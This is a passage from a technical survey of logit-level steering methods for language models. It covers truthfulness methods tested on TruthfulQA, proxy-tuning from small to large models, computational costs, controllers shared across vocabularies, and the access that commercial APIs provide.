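Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, to test whether methods that had helped base models still help instruction-tuned ones. With ordinary greedy decoding, a judge model rated 61.1 percent of Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers both truthful and informative. The table shows how each method changed that share.

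| Method | Kind | Questions | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before answering | Prompting | 200 | +12.0 |
| Criticising and revising the answer | Prompting | 817 | +3.1 |
| Temperature of 0.3 | Sampling | 817 | +1.0 |
| TRACE-LD, a trained logit adapter | Steering | 817 | −2.0 |
| Contrastive decoding | Steering | 100 | −2.0 |
| Low-rank adapter | Fine-tuning | 100 | −10.0 |

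The 95 percent interval for TRACE-LD runs from −4.9 to +1.1, so the result is compatible with no effect. The fine-tuning result is weak evidence because it comes from only 100 questions. On the first 100 questions, the interval for TRACE-LD was 18 points wide.

DoLa, which contrasts the predictions of different layers, raised scores by 12 to 17 points on the original Llama models. In Sun's implementation, its best setting scored one point below greedy decoding. Gains measured on base models may therefore shrink or disappear on instruction-tuned ones, possibly for style as well. The poor steering results are weaker evidence about politeness or reading level, because a model usually knows several politer ways to say the same thing, whereas reweighting tokens can't supply a fact it doesn't know.

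The measured effect of self-criticism in the study also depended on the judge. Scores rose by 3.1 points when Llama 3.3 70B was the judge but fell by 3.9 points when GPT-6 Astra scored the same answers. The disagreement came almost entirely from revisions that were longer than the first answer. Revisions had twice the token limit of first answers, and 595 of the 817 first answers had stopped mid-sentence. A comparison of polite replies could have the same problem, so every method should be tested with the same length limit and more than one judge.

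### Transferring fine-tuning from a small model

Fine-tuning a large model can be too expensive, or impossible when its owner doesn't release the weights. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, fine-tune a small model instead and transfer the effect through the logits:

$$\tilde z = z_{\text{large}} + \big(z_{\text{small, tuned}} - z_{\text{small, untuned}}\big)$$

This is the DExperts formula with α set to 1. The method, called proxy-tuning, uses the tuned small model as the expert and its untuned version as the anti-expert, so it needs no model trained on unwanted text. If fine-tuning raises the small model's probability for "please" from 0.02 to 0.10 and leaves "now" at 0.10, the large model's odds of "please" against "now" become five times as high.

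In the main experiment, the 7B versions of Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat steered the untuned 13B and 70B models. The last column shows what share of the improvement from direct fine-tuning the 70B model achieved with steering.

| Test | 7B Chat alone | 70B untuned | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B Chat | Share of gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests, win rate (%) | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97 |
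| School mathematics, correct (%) | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53 |
| Toxic continuations (%) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice (%) | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65 |
| TruthfulQA, truthful and informative (%) | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121 |

Liu, Han and colleagues report that proxy-tuning recovered an average of 88.1 percent of the gain from direct fine-tuning for the 70B model and 91.1 percent for the 13B model. The results varied widely between tasks. Proxy-tuning recovered only about half of the gain in mathematics, but it did better than direct fine-tuning on the last test, which raises the average.

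Proxy-tuning seems better suited to style than to difficult reasoning. On TruthfulQA, the words whose probability rose most included "Here", "Additionally" and "While", which come from phrases such as "While some people may". Across four of the tests, proxy-tuning changed the model's first choice of token at only 14 to 25 percent of positions, most often near the start of a reply. Still, none of the experiments tested control of one particular style, such as politeness. The closest was the toxicity test, where the small tuned model did just as well alone. The benefit of using the large model is that its answers have better content.

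Proxy-tuning a large model doesn't always work better than using the small tuned model alone. On one of two programming tests, the proxy-tuned 70B model solved 50.6 percent of the problems, while the small model tuned for programming solved 53.6 percent. The small tuned model is also much cheaper to run, so it is worth testing alone before trying proxy-tuning.

### Running costs

The extra computation needed for steering depends on the size of the controller relative to the base model. Deng and Raffel calculated the number of operations per generated token, with the unsteered model set to 1.

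| Method | GPT-2 Large | LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| GeDi | 1.9 | 1.01 |
| DExperts | 3.0 | 1.02 |
| RAD | 3.4 | 1.03 |
| PPLM | 4.0 | 4.00 |

RAD runs a copy of GPT-2 Small for each of 20 candidate tokens, which takes about 3.4 billion operations per generated token. That is more than twice the 1.4 billion operations GPT-2 Large needs, but small compared with the 129 billion for LLaMA 65B. PPLM's computational overhead stays high with larger models because its extra passes run through the base model.

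The low figures for GeDi and DExperts on LLaMA are hypothetical. They are calculated for controllers made from GPT-2, which has a different vocabulary, so its logits can't be added directly to LLaMA's. With two copies of LLaMA 7B as expert and anti-expert, the same calculation gives a figure of about 1.20 for DExperts.

Operation counts also underestimate the delay. For proxy-tuning, two 7B models should add about 20 percent to the operations of a 70B model, but when Liu, Han and colleagues ran the three models one after another, generation took 42 to 63 percent longer than with the directly tuned 70B model. With the 13B model, it took about 2.4 times as long. Running the models at the same time removed most of the delay in a pilot test but required three GPUs instead of one. RAD also needs memory for every candidate's stored calculations, which reduces the number of requests a GPU can serve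 at once.

A fine-tuned model adds no cost per token, but training it has an upfront cost. Suppose fine-tuning costs as much as generating 50 million tokens. Ignoring the cost of building the controller, steering that adds 50 percent to the cost of each token becomes more expensive than fine-tuning after 100 million tokens. With a controller that adds 3 percent, this happens after about 1.7 billion tokens. Steering is therefore most attractive for a large model with a small controller, or for an attribute that few requests need.

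Prompting also adds computation to every request, because the model has to process the instruction and any examples each time. Choosing the best of several outputs multiplies the computation needed for generation by the number of outputs, so the 128 rewrites in Chang and colleagues' test are a benchmark rather than a realistic way to serve users.

### Using one controller with several models

A controller can often steer models other than the one it was built for, even from a different family, but they must share its vocabulary. DExperts and proxy-tuning add logits entry by entry, so if entry 500 stands for "soup" in one vocabulary and "ing" in another, the correction meant for "soup" is applied to "ing". Because the Llama 2 models share a vocabulary, the same 7B pair could steer both the 13B and the 70B model.

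RAD works even when the base model and reward model have different vocabularies, because the reward model scores text. RAD converts each candidate back to text, which the reward model then splits into its own tokens. This second split can cause errors. For example, the base model's next token might be "unf", the start of "unfriendly", while the reward model normally splits that word into "un" and "friendly". The reward model then has to score a fragment that was rare in its training data.

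Deng and Raffel suspect that such mismatches weakened RAD on LLaMA, but they didn't test this by training a reward model with LLaMA's tokenizer. Other differences between the models could also be responsible.

### What a commercial service allows

An operator who has downloaded a model's weights can use any of these methods, but with a commercial model that runs on its provider's computers, the operator can use only those the provider's interface supports.

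| Method | What the service has to offer |
|---|---|
| Plain request, or choosing among several outputs | Generated text |
| Fixed boost for chosen words | A setting that adds a bias to the logits of given tokens |
| SWAI, DExperts, RAD and proxy-tuning | Many token probabilities at each step, and a way to continue a partial reply |
| Fine-tuning | A training service that accepts the available data, such as demonstrations or preference pairs |

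Logit-level steering can work with only partial access to the logits. In 2021, OpenAI's API gave Liu and colleagues only the 100 most likely tokens at each step of GPT-3 Ada, but DExperts still worked about as well as it did on GPT-2.

The interface for a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 returned only the top five tokens, and every call started a new reply. Liu, Han and colleagues therefore couldn't add a chosen token and ask for the next one, so they couldn't steer a whole sentence. They could test proxy-tuning only on multiple-choice questions about recent news, where the answer was a single letter. Accuracy rose from 54.2 to 56.5 percent, even though the small tuned model answered only 37.2 percent correctly by itself.

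A fixed bias doesn't require the service to return probabilities, but it gives cruder control than SWAI, which chooses the tokens to boost at each position. If none of the words on the fixed list is likely at a given position, the bias would have almost no effect.

OpenAI set a limit of 100 tokens for one model and five for a later one, so access to an older model is a poor guide to access to a newer one. A team should check the provider's current documentation for the exact model version it plans to use, including how many token probabilities the service returns, whether it can continue a partial reply, and whether it accepts logit biases or training data.
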